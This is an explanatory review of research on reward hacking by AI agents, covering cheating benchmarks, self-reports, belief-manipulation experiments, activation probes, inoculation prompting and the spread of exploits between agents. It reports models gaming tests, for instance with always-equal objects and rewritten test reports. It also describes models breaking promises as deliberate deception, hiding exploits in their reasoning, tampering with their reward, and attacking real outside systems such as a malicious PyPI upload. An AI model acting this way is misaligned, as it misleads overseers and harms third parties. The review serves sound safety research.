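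The middle column of the table also fits the idea that unstated rules matter. For both Gemini and Astra, the score with a reminder is much closer to the Gray Swan score than the original score is. This is a guess based on only two models' scores, not on Gray Swan's prompts.

The tasks also differ. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file harms someone in a way that reading a planted answer does not, and a model may be more careful about one than the other. The agent may also have failed to check whether anyone needed the file, in which case it did not recognise the problem.

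For Claude Opus 5.5, much of the difference comes from one category. It attempted to cheat in 62% of CheatBench's mathematics tasks, mostly by opening an archive said to contain a proof, and in at most 20% of the tasks in any other category. Without mathematics, its CheatBench average would be 5.6%, which is within the 1.2% to 7.8% uncertainty range Faisal gives for its Gray Swan score.

The software that connects a model to its tools can affect its cheating rate even more than the choice of tasks does. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Other models changed much less. Comparing two benchmarks that use different software could therefore be very misleading for some models but not others.

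The results suggest that unstated rules explain a large part of Astra's gap, and that differences between the tasks explain most of Claude Opus 5.5's. They are much weaker evidence on whether GPT-6.2 is an improvement on GPT-6, which would require running both on the same tasks. Unstated rules also do not explain every model's behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited more than half of the opportunities on both benchmarks, and a direct instruction not to cheat did little to stop it.

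Even a 0.8% risk matters for an agent that works all day. If each opportunity carried that risk independently, an agent that encountered 100 would have a 55% chance of exploiting at least one.

### What a model's own account can show

A model's answer about its own exploit most directly shows what it can work out when asked. o3's ten answers of "no" show that it could tell the plan didn't match the user's intention when it was given the plan in writing and asked about that intention. They don't show that this judgement played any part when o3 wrote the plan, since another copy of o3 reading the plan for the first time might have given the same answers.

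Reasoning written before the action is better evidence on this point. In the case of Claude Opus 5 and the colleague's file, the model had already written the judgement and acted anyway. But written reasoning may leave out what influenced the action, and its absence shows very little. In Thaman's data, 28% of exploit episodes had no stated reason, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning before the actions AISI flagged.

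A model's answer that the exploit was allowed is harder to interpret. The model may have misunderstood the rules, or it may be giving the most acceptable description of something it knew was forbidden. The test for children's loopholes could help here too, because a model that really misreads the scope of its tasks should sometimes avoid attacks that the rules permit. AISI's monitor looked for cheating, so its counts would not have included such mistakes.

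A model's general statements about its character are even weaker evidence. METR found that models would claim their developers had trained them to be safe and aligned, so they would never do anything like reward hacking, and then reward hack anyway. Training can teach a model to give that answer without changing what it does on a coding task.

Self-reports may be of limited use to a developer trying to detect exploits. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs, which is close to AISI's figures. When asked, it describes its behaviour as wrong in 45% of the runs where it cheated and in 5% of the honest ones (the 5% is invented for illustration). Out of 1,000 runs, it would admit wrongdoing in 45 cheating runs and 45 honest ones, so an admission would mean a 50% chance that it cheated. It would admit nothing in the other 910 runs, 55 of which involve cheating, so the absence of an admission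 would lower the chance of cheating only from 10% to 6%.

METR had more success with reasoning than AISI had with self-reports. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR used a language model to search the reasoning from 2,752 of its past queries to o3, then read the 15 highest-scoring cases. In those cases, the reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its output. Such evidence is available only while models have no incentive to hide it. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit, training will also favour exploits that the monitor misses. Rogero notes that models trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning can learn to disguise it while still using the exploit.

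Even an honest and complete report would not settle why the model acted as it did. o3 could have recognised that its plan went against the user's wishes and pursued the score anyway, or it could have recognised this only when asked. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change what a model believes about its task or examine its internal activity while it chooses.

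## Misread intent or pursuit of the score: what drives an exploit

A model that submits a list of expected outputs instead of a working program may have misjudged what the user wanted, perhaps taking the task to be a puzzle about passing tests. Or it may have known that the user wanted a working program and submitted the list because it would pass. The submission and the score are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

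A model that exploits a task because it misread its user should stop once it learns what the user wants, whereas a model that pursues the score should stop only when it learns that the exploit no longer scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern in the model that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to high reward. A model can pursue the score in this sense without valuing reward for its own sake. Redwood offers the definition as a way of predicting behaviour, and does not claim that anything inside the model looks like a motive or a belief.

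Ordinary instructions rarely show whether a model misread the user's intent or pursued the score, because they change its beliefs about both. A model told "Don't cheat" learns what the user wants, but it may also infer that cheating will lower its score. GPT-6 Astra mostly stopped cheating on CheatBench when it read those words, which is consistent with either explanation.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions about rules and the stakes somewhat more independently. It gave five models text games such as Wordle, along with files that contained a planted solution or a bug. The models used these exploits less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it forbade hacking, though the exploits never disappeared. Other prompts raised the stakes without mentioning rules, either by promising reward for winning and punishment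 for losing or by telling the model that it would be replaced if it failed. These prompts made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models used exploits less under more pressure. A model that simply pursued the score should have used them more, unless it didn't believe the threats.

### Changing one belief at a time

A cleaner test would change a model's beliefs about its user while holding fixed its beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its work, and then do the reverse. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research came close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They made the model's beliefs about what its user wanted conflict with its beliefs about what its grader rewarded, then swapped the two.

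Simply stating the beliefs in the prompt would not have worked, because capable models treat such statements as a possible test. One model that read about a conflict between user and grader sided with the user, which looked obedient, but the reason it gave was that graders would reward this choice.

They also found that changing a single belief gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write them in place of ordinary loops. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. So the researchers gave the user, or another party, the opposite preference. Their method has four steps:

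1. Write a description of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another in which the preferences are reversed.
2. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, since the model might just imitate that.
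3. Train one copy of the model on the first world's documents and another copy on the second's.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, in this case comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its alternative. $G_f$ means the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the opposing party prefers the alternative.

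| What the model follows | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| A fixed habit | No change | No change | Near zero |

The last row covers a model that learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, and repeats it without considering anybody's preferences. Turner objected that reward can produce this kind of behaviour in a model that doesn't represent reward, and the method would not classify such a model as reward-seeking.

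### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. All came from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

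Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more responsive to documents about people's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but smaller on two of the four main sets of tasks, where the evidence was mixed.

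Because a loop harms nobody, the researchers also tested a choice with more at stake. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but the task then turns out to require it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
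|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown a negative gap. Believing that the grader wanted completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% was also close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

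In one run that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it stopped, decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception". Misread intent can't explain that run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives another example, this one without altered beliefs. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

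### How far to trust the gap

To test the method on models with known preferences, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, every version showed its largest gaps in favour of the party it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader when the user and grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this mostly to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

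A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by changing the test files. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned changing test files, so a model that had learned only that trick would have had no reason to switch to comprehensions.

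Some doubts remain about the o3 result, which comes from a single training run. The models often failed to recall the documents during more complicated tasks. In one published run, the late checkpoint recalled what the grader wanted but not what the leadership wanted, so it wasn't really choosing between the two. If later checkpoints think about graders more often, part of the growing gap could reflect what they recall rather than how they act on it. The researchers examined several such alternatives, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and concluded that none accounts for the trend. That seems reasonable for the promise-breaking result, where the change is very large.

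We also can't tell from the gap why a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI system might want a high reward for the current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want to be deployed regardless of its reward. Any of these motives would lead it to follow the grader in the experiment.

### Reading a concept from the network

Another way to find out whether a model knows it is using an exploit is to look at its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) looked for a pattern of activations that corresponds to the idea of an illegitimate shortcut.

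They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters, with no programming in them. The two sentences in a pair were as alike as possible, except that one involved a shortcut. The researchers used 60 pairs to calculate a direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the list of activations at the end of the shortcut sentence in pair $i$, $h_i^-$ is the list for its partner, and $N$ is 60. Multiplying new activations by $d$ gives a shortcut score. On the 20 pairs held back for validation, the shortcut sentence scored higher every time. A method that was right only 86% of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. Ranking two nearly identical sentences is also easier than judging one sentence alone.

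They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their answers. Both eventually learned to replace the tests with code that always passes. The average shortcut score rose as these exploits became more common, but stayed flat in training runs without access to the tests. When an exploit was compared with another answer, the exploit had the higher shortcut score about 97% of the time, whereas scores for wordiness, formality and code style distinguished the two little better than chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the exploits less closely.

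The shortcut direction was nearly identical before and after reinforcement learning, so the models had the concept before they learned the exploit. This is good evidence that a policy can represent something like intent, even in models far smaller than o3.

A high shortcut score is much weaker evidence about what caused the exploit than about what the model recognises. A network trained on human text will recognise many things about a passage, even one it has just written, and most of them may not influence what it does next. The score could be high because the model recognises a rewritten test as a shortcut, just as it would if somebody else had written it. Wu and Tang also suppressed the exploit by reducing the reward for answers with high shortcut scores, but this would work with any accurate detector, whether or not the model used the concept in choosing its answer. To show that the model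 used the concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### From "correct" to "the tests will accept it"

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) changed the models' activations and also tracked the models' statements about exploits during training. They trained several models on competitive programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. One exploit was to return an object that tests as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether each program worked.

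At regular intervals, the researchers asked the model whether each program in a fixed set solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests and, if it was wrong but would pass, why. The model became able to judge correctness at about step 27 of training, to predict which programs would pass the tests at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. It did not start using exploits frequently until about step 164.

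The model's reasoning about the same exploits also changed. At step 40, it treated 82% of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In an example from early in training, the model writes that the always-equal object ensures "equality with the target". Later, it writes that it will submit the object because the tests will accept it, even though the object doesn't solve the problem.

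Misread intent therefore fits this model's early exploits fairly well, and pursuit of the score fits most of the later ones. The model used its exploits more even as it learned to recognise them as failures, because the reward depended only on the incomplete tests.

When the researchers replaced those tests with the complete ones, the share of answers that were exploits fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, though the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. After 80 steps they switched back to the earlier tests, and frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to develop the first time.

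To test whether the knowledge matters when exploits do earn reward, Beigi and colleagues found directions for all three abilities and removed them from the model's activations. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing comparison directions had less effect on exploits, so the model was probably using at least some of this information. But the intervention also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests and increased ordinary failures, so its effect wasn't limited to exploits.

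The researchers removed the three directions together, so the main result does not show which one mattered. A model that pursues the score needs to predict what the tests will accept. It has no obvious need for its own judgement that the program is wrong, and that judgement could be present throughout without affecting what the model does.

### A model trained on exploitable tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. Its researchers trained one of the company's large Claude models on 80 environments that they knew were exploitable, all taken from real training runs. They wanted to approximate what might happen to a developer that made little effort to find and fix such flaws.

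The model learned to exploit them, and then went much further in simulated tests. In one, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the evaluation was out of scope. It described an outside company's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint this training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

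A later test compared the model trained on exploits with eight production models. It was a simplified version of a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, apparently to cheat on their tests. The task had no honest solution, and under the rules in the prompt, exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. Anthropic reports that the exploit-trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%), while none of the production models did so in any run.

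Misread intent poorly explains the behaviour of a model that has read the limits of its task, recognised that a target lies outside them and attacked it. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It misbehaved mainly where there was a grader to satisfy, and acted much like an ordinary model in tests where there was no clear grader or no misconduct would have scored well. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

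We would expect that contrast if agents pursue the score, but it may be smaller than it appears. A test with no grader usually has no exploit either, so agents may behave well there partly because they have nothing to exploit. The cleanest comparison would give agents the same exploit with and without a score attached.

### Discounting the evidence

Anthropic's September 2026 study of four real incidents suggests that a model's belief about its situation can change to fit what the model is already doing. Both explanations instead treat that belief as settled before the model acts.

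In each incident, a Claude model had to find a hidden flag in a cybersecurity exercise. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into outsiders' systems. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

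The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

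So the model could recognise the evidence, but mostly didn't while it was pursuing its plan. In response to questions inserted soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of answers. Within a couple of hundred actions, that share had fallen to about 15%.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to its plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without them, it took the next step outside its intended environment about 45% of the time. Only telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped the original upload completely. Even then, the model searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

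If the model had simply misunderstood, the earlier evidence should have corrected it. A model pursuing the flag no matter what should have continued even after the outright statement, unless it took the statement to mean that this route would not lead to the flag. Anthropic calls the behavior biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify continuing. It also describes the behavior as reckless, meaning that the model is willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

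Another experiment supports this reading. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A model that had only been unsure about the scope should still have known it three turns later, and one that cared only about the flag had little reason to stop at all. Roth and colleagues saw something similar in Wordle, where a model that had used an exploit in one game almost always used it again, though that model had also learned where to find the solution.

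Biased reasoning isn't always this persistent. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could access was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Anthropic replayed the run with a command the model could use to give up if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model used the command every time, within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that the pressure of a task it could neither finish nor abandon was a large part of the cause.

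The source of the bias is unclear. Anthropic found milder forms in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for the models it checked, but they did not become more common as training went on. In the most common form, the model noticed that it was breaking a rule and argued that the tests wouldn't check, which is hard to tell apart from pursuit of the score. Training also takes place largely in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one when in doubt. More training on appropriate limits seems to reduce the bias. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach such limits, including impossible ones that reward the model for admitting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

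### Which explanation fits which exploit

The most useful evidence is what made a model stop, and what failed to.

| Case | What changed the behaviour | What made little difference | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra using a chess engine | Rewording the purpose of the test | – | Misread intent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacking a real company | A notice that access was not permitted | More evidence that the company was real | Misread permission |
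| o3 copying a reference model | A threat of disqualification | A ban on copying | Pursuit of the score |
| Late o3 checkpoint breaking a promise | A new belief about the grader | The leadership's opposite preference | Pursuit of the score |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploading a package | An outright statement that the host was real | Strong but less direct evidence | Biased reasoning |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the hardest of these cases to classify. It attacked a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the model's rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the user stopped it entirely.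 So its behaviour did depend on whether it thought the attack was allowed. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Its mistake was honest but careless, because it could have worked this out before the attack by asking itself the same question, which it did only 1.5% of the time in replays.

Evidence from both the released o3 and its training checkpoints suggests that the model exploits tasks in pursuit of the score, not because it misreads the user's intent. o3 told METR ten times out of ten that its plan went against the user's intention. In a small replication of METR's work, a threat curbed the exploit when a ban did not, which fits this explanation because only the threat changed the reward the exploit would bring; the ban just repeated what the user wanted. Neither finding is conclusive alone, since the replication was small and the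 checkpoints lacked the released model's safety training.

Many other cases can't be classified as either yet. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after the developers of the Qwen models blocked their usual way of looking up answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This looks like determined pursuit of the score, but an agent could also mistake a blocked command for a technical fault and work around it in good faith. Telling the agent why the command failed would help distinguish the two.

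Different exploits by the same model can also have different explanations. At the last checkpoint for which Beigi and colleagues report the model's judgments, it still judged 14% of the exploits correct and was unsure about another 12%. Clearer instructions might have helped with those, but would probably have done little about the other 74%, which the model already judged wrong.

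## Telling a model during training which solutions are permitted

An instruction in a finished model's prompt affects only the task at hand, but the same instruction in a training prompt can have lasting effects because the learning algorithm adjusts the model based on how it responds. A developer who can't find every flaw in a reward function might therefore leave the flaws in place and change the prompt's instructions about using them.

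### From coding exploits to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to exploit its training tasks, then looked for wider changes in its behaviour. They first trained it on invented documents that described several exploits, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those exploits worked. One exploit ended the test program early and signalled success. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, like the one in Beigi and colleagues' study. A third added a file that made the testing software report failures as passes.

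According to Rogero's summary, once the model had learned to exploit the tasks, it was much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. None of this had earned it any reward. The documents alone did not have this effect, so the rewards for exploiting the tasks seem to have made the difference. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

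Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that further safety training, with a reward based on human ratings, eliminated the misconduct on tests that resembled ordinary chats. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues got a larger effect from a much simpler change: telling the model in its training prompt that the exploits were allowed. The model still exploited the tasks and earned the same rewards for it, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

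The effect may depend a good deal on the model and how its developer trained it. Open models in a similar set-up reliably learn the same exploits, but their wider misconduct varies from run to run, and permissive prompts have had no clear effect on that misconduct.

### Why permission might change what a model learns

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model has already learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When reward strengthens the cheating, it also strengthens the other behaviour. If the prompt says that the exploit is acceptable, using it no longer fits the pattern of bad behaviour, so rewarding it strengthens the other bad behaviour less.

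*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account that doesn't mention character at all. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the starting model gives some response under an ordinary prompt, and $p_s$ the probability that it gives the same response under a prompt that asks for the exploit. If $r$ is the reward that training seems to give the response under the ordinary prompt, then what remains for training to teach under the other prompt is

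$$r - \beta\,\log\frac{p_s}{p_0}$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the prompt alone makes the response, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Suppose a flawed reward pushes a model towards using an exploit 95% of the time. If the model initially uses the exploit 5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, training has to raise the exploit's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, from −2.9 to 2.9. If the permissive prompt already raises the rate to 80%, the log-odds start at 1.4 and need to rise by only 1.6 instead of 5.9. Because the prompt already produces most of the behaviour, training has to change the parameters less, which leaves less that could carry over to other prompts.

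On this account, the prompts that best elicit an exploit should also inoculate against it best. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using supervised training on example answers, with no reinforcement learning. In one of their four settings, the examples were programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. The prompts asked for such programs during training but not during evaluation. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour and how well it inoculated against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

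A fifth comparison is harder to explain. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 base model hard-code solutions, but they still worked. With two of the four prompts, a model trained only on hard-coded programs wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. The prompts may have raised the probability of hard-coding by too little to show up in samples, but such a small effect could hardly have accounted for most of the behaviour.

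Alternatively, the model may simply learn to behave one way with the training prompt and another way without it. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, and these did much worse, so a difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later research that attributes part of the effect to using any fixed training prompt. The exact wording also matters, for reasons nobody has explained. In a mathematics task that taught flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

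### A label outside the reward

The two imaginary designers of the CoastRunners boat wanted different things but had identical training records, so they got identical policies. Two developers who train a language model on the same exploitable tasks can have records that differ by one sentence in the prompt, and the resulting models may differ in how readily they sabotage safety research. The update still depends only on observations, actions and rewards, but one of the observations now contains information about what the developer accepts. The 2016 argument is therefore right about reward but does not cover everything a training run contains. The boat could not have used such a sentence, because it only affects a model that already understands words like "allowed".

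Training still strengthens an exploit when the model is told it is permitted, because the exploit still earns more reward than the intended route. The permission changes the other behaviour that the model learns along with the exploit.

Whether the permission is true is also debatable. If a developer wants working programs but tells the model that passing the tests is all that matters, she has described the reward accurately but misstated what she wants. If she says she wants to find weaknesses in her tests, and means it, then she intends the model to exploit them during that training run.

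Inoculation prompting requires fairly little advance knowledge. A prompt that permits reward hacking in general also covers exploits the developer has never noticed, and leaves it to the model to recognise them. But the developer must still suspect the right kind of problem, because permission to cheat on tests probably wouldn't help with flattery. In an experiment where restaurant reviews mentioning the ambience always had high ratings, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt describing this pattern precisely worked better than a vague one.

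### Five descriptions of the same exploits

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models with five prompts from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Each prompt explained the same three exploits but included a different statement about using them.

| Framing | What the prompt says about the exploits |
|---|---|
| Please hack | Use them whenever possible, because this helps the developers test their environments and counts as aligned behaviour |
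| Hacking is okay | The only goal is to pass the grading script, and the task description is merely a guide |
| Neutral | Language models have been seen doing these things, with no judgement added |
| Don't hack | They are undesirable, so solve the problems normally |
| Hacking is misaligned | They are undesirable, and only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use them |

Hu and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came mostly from tests that all three exploits could pass. A stricter checker, not used in training, showed whether each program worked.

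Under every framing, the models learned to pass the tests while solving almost none of the problems. The two prohibitions delayed the exploits and made them modestly less common. Every training example included a statement of what the developer wanted, but the reward still largely overrode it.

The framings had a much larger effect on what most of the models wrote in their reasoning. A language model judged whether the reasoning behind each exploit openly described it, hid it or presented it as legitimate. The table gives the share of exploits that the reasoning openly described.

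| Model | Please hack | Okay | Neutral | Don't hack | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | 99% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 98% | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 90% |

The reward included a small amount for putting reasoning in the right format, but nothing for hiding exploits or admitting to them. When the prompt permitted the exploits, all four models were open about using them. When the prompt forbade the exploits, the Qwen models almost always concealed them, while Gemma mostly stayed open. A developer who adds a prohibition without fixing the tests may therefore get nearly as many exploits and find them harder to spot.

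The smaller Qwen model often described its exploits as safeguards. Hu and colleagues checked whether it could still recognise them by asking it directly, and it identified them as reward hacks. But when they asked about a program it was considering writing, it more often answered that the exploit would prevent reward hacking. This looks more like rationalisation than misunderstanding, although the evidence comes from a single small model.

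These runs measured exploits and reasoning, so they don't show which framing best prevents wider misconduct.

### When other agents copy an exploit

Hu and colleagues also studied whether exploits spread between agents that work together. They used models that had learned about the exploits from documents, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' main experiment, and whose prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking. After this training, each model served as a teammate whose earlier programs another model could consult.

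The other models had no such training, and some were much more capable. After seeing ten passing programs by a Qwen model that tended to alter the test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 altered the reports in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A Gemma model that ended the tests early had less influence, perhaps because its trick looked less like ordinary programming. Claude Opus 4.7 copied that trick in 19% of programs.

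In some tests the agents formed a chain, each learning from passing programs by the one before. Whether an exploit spreads when it is still rare depends on

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

where $k$ is the number of programs an agent sees, $\theta_1$ is the chance that it uses the exploit after seeing one exploiting program among them, and $u_0$ is its success rate when it sees none. With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, an agent that normally passes 40% of the time gives $\mathcal{R} = 1.25$, and the exploit spreads. At 80% the value is about 0.63, and the exploit dies out because honest programs crowd it out. This fits the experiments, where exploits mostly faded over the full set of tasks but persisted or grew in several chains on hard ones.

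In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains on hard tasks, the programs that ended the tests early also acquired comments justifying the exploit, and these became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Such comments may work like a permissive prompt, except that no designer wrote them. A developer's own label isn't passed on with the program in the same way. The next agent sees a program and the fact that it passed, from which it can learn no more about the designer's intent than it could from a reward.

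Asking the coder to review its own work reduced the number of exploits, and so did adding a separate reviewing agent, though the reviewers also rejected some legitimate solutions.

### When the permission comes back

If a model learns that exploits are acceptable when the prompt permits them, a similar prompt might later bring back the misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised training. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prompt should account for the bad code and so keep the training from affecting other behaviour. The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given a prompt describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model. They call this conditional misalignment.

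In another experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a particular formatting instruction was present. Training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this behavior when the prompt was absent from the test. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had the same effect. These figures don't establish a typical rate, because results varied widely between training runs and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers.

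The experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably make the problem look worse. Supervised training often uses another model's answers, while in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

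Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the restored prompt was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that wrote no reasoning, and 3.1% when the data included reasoning. A model that writes that the user wants a wrong answer has in effect repeated the permission in its own words. Consistent with this, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on finished runs rewritten to include a permissive prompt did not prevent the misconduct.

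Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself, so it is still unknown how much conditional misalignment remains in models like Claude. A developer could test for it with the training prompt and its variants, but some triggers share only a few words with that prompt, and nobody could list them all.

Researchers are trying to fix this. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a training step that brings back the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would have without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After later training on risky advice, its models gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for models without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did even better on those questions.

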